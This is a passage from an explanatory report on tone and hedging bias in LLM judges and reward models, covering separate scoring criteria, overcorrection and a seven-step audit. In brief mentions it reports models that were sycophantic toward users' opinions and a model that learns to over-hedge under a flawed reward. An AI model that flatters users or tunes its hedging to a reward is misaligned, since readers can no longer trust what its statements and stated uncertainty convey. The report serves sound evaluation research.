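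The method requires access to the reward model's weights, so it cannot correct a prompted judge available only through an API.

### Changing what the judge has to answer

An evaluator can ask for separate scores for correctness, communication and stated uncertainty. The rubric that Gaebler and colleagues derived from Claude's constitution has separate criteria for overstated certainty, excessively harsh feedback and excessively soft feedback. When the reward is a weighted sum, separate criteria for harshness and softness let a developer penalise both extremes. A single scale from harsh to soft would reward one extreme at any weight other than zero.

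Separate criteria also let the developer constrain the sign of a weight. If the labels favour confident answers, a fitted reward may give overstated certainty a positive weight unless the developer requires that weight to be zero or negative. Gaebler and colleagues made a similar correction for sycophancy by penalising it in the reward. The models they trained became much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics outside the training data.

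A sign constraint works only for something that is bad in every context, such as overstating certainty. Hedging is sometimes appropriate, so a criterion should measure whether the stated certainty matches the evidence, not how much the answer hedges. Bias can also return through another criterion. If a judge gives confident answers higher scores for clarity, a reward fitted to labels that favour confidence will put more weight on clarity.

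Asking about each criterion separately does not guarantee separate judgments. For example, an emotional tone lowered the typed decision models' verdicts on every criterion. A stricter approach would hide the tone from the judge that scores correctness. One model could extract the factual claims, as Luo and colleagues did for doctors' replies, and a judge could check only those. The extraction would probably introduce some mistakes and drop some hedges, so a second judge would have to read the full answer and score its stated uncertainty.

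Reference answers give the judge a more reliable basis for scoring than style, but they don't always prevent tone from affecting the score. All the judges in EMBER and PolyJudge-Uncertain had a reference answer, yet GPT-4o still penalised hedges in EMBER, while GPT-4o-mini hardly did in PolyJudge-Uncertain. Neither experiment repeated the test without the reference, so they don't show how much it helped. Some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence or answering an open medical question, may not have a single reference answer.

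The main drawback of separate scores is that they require more grading calls. Gaebler and colleagues left out most of their criteria partly for this reason. Scoring correctness, communication and uncertainty separately would take far fewer calls than a long rubric, but still three times as many as a single score. The scores must also be combined into a single ranking or reward at some point. A benchmark operator can compare correctness first and use communication only to break ties. A developer who needs one number for training has to decide how much weight to give kindness and calibration.

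### Overcorrection

A judge that always ignores tone will make mistakes on tasks where tone is part of a good answer. The Capital One warning is an instruction to focus only on factual correctness, which suits science questions. If an evaluator used it for replies to grieving users, a cold reply could score higher than a kind one that contained fewer facts.

Telling a judge not to penalise hedges has a similar risk. Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe. One reply says that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and that the patient should ask a doctor about alternatives. Another says, "I'm not sure. It may or may not be safe, depending on the situation." The second reply contains no false statement, so a judge that looks for errors and never penalises hedging may score it as highly as the first. A better instruction would tell the judge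 to accept a hedge on a specific claim when the evidence is uncertain, but to penalise a hedge on a settled fact or an answer that leaves out the claim the user needs.

A test that makes only the wrong answer sound confident cannot detect overcorrection. In an invented example, a judge chooses the right answer in 90% of pairs when both answers are plain. Because the judge is biased toward confident wording, this falls to 80% when the wrong answer sounds confident and rises to 95% when the right one does. After a successful remedy, all three figures would be 90%. After an overcorrection, the judge might score 97% when the wrong answer sounds confident and 73% when the right one does. The Capital One confidence test has this design, so the overcorrected judge would score highest on it.

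Training on an overcorrected reward could make hedges less useful to readers. The model in the earlier example hedges 10% of its safe claims and 90% of its doubtful ones, with equal numbers of each. If hedges now earn 0.1 more reward and β is 0.05, the odds of a hedge rise by a factor of 7.4, and the model hedges 45% of the safe claims and 98.5% of the doubtful ones. The share of hedges that mark a doubtful claim then falls from 90% to about 69%.

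### A short audit

A developer can check a judge for tone bias, and a remedy for overcorrection, with the following procedure:

1. Collect pairs from the judge's real task with human labels. Include pairs with a clear winner and pairs of equally good answers.
2. Add each cue to the better answer, then to the worse answer, then to both. Make a neutral rewrite of each answer as a control for the effect of rewriting.
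3. Have people who do not know the purpose of the test check a sample of the rewrites for changes in content or clarity. If none of 60 fails, the true failure rate is probably below 5%.
4. Submit every unchanged pair twice and every altered pair once, with the answers in both orders.
5. For each placement, report the excess and the change in the share of verdicts for the answer with the cue.
6. Include tasks where tone should count, such as replies to grieving users and medical cases with a missing test result. Have people choose the better version, and measure how often the judge agrees.
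7. After applying a remedy, repeat the whole test along with a general test of accuracy.

With 400 pairs and four cues, steps 2 to 4 require 12,800 verdicts. At the prices in Lukassen and colleagues' study, these would cost less than $110 even with the most expensive LLM judge, so the human checks are likely to cost more. If a judge repeats 98% of its verdicts and keeps 90% after a cue, 400 pairs are enough to estimate the excess to within about three percentage points.

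A successful remedy brings the shift in step 5 close to zero on factual tasks for both placements. If the remedy also lowers the judge's agreement with people in step 6, the judge has stopped responding to tone where tone is part of the answer, and the developer should limit the remedy to factual questions.
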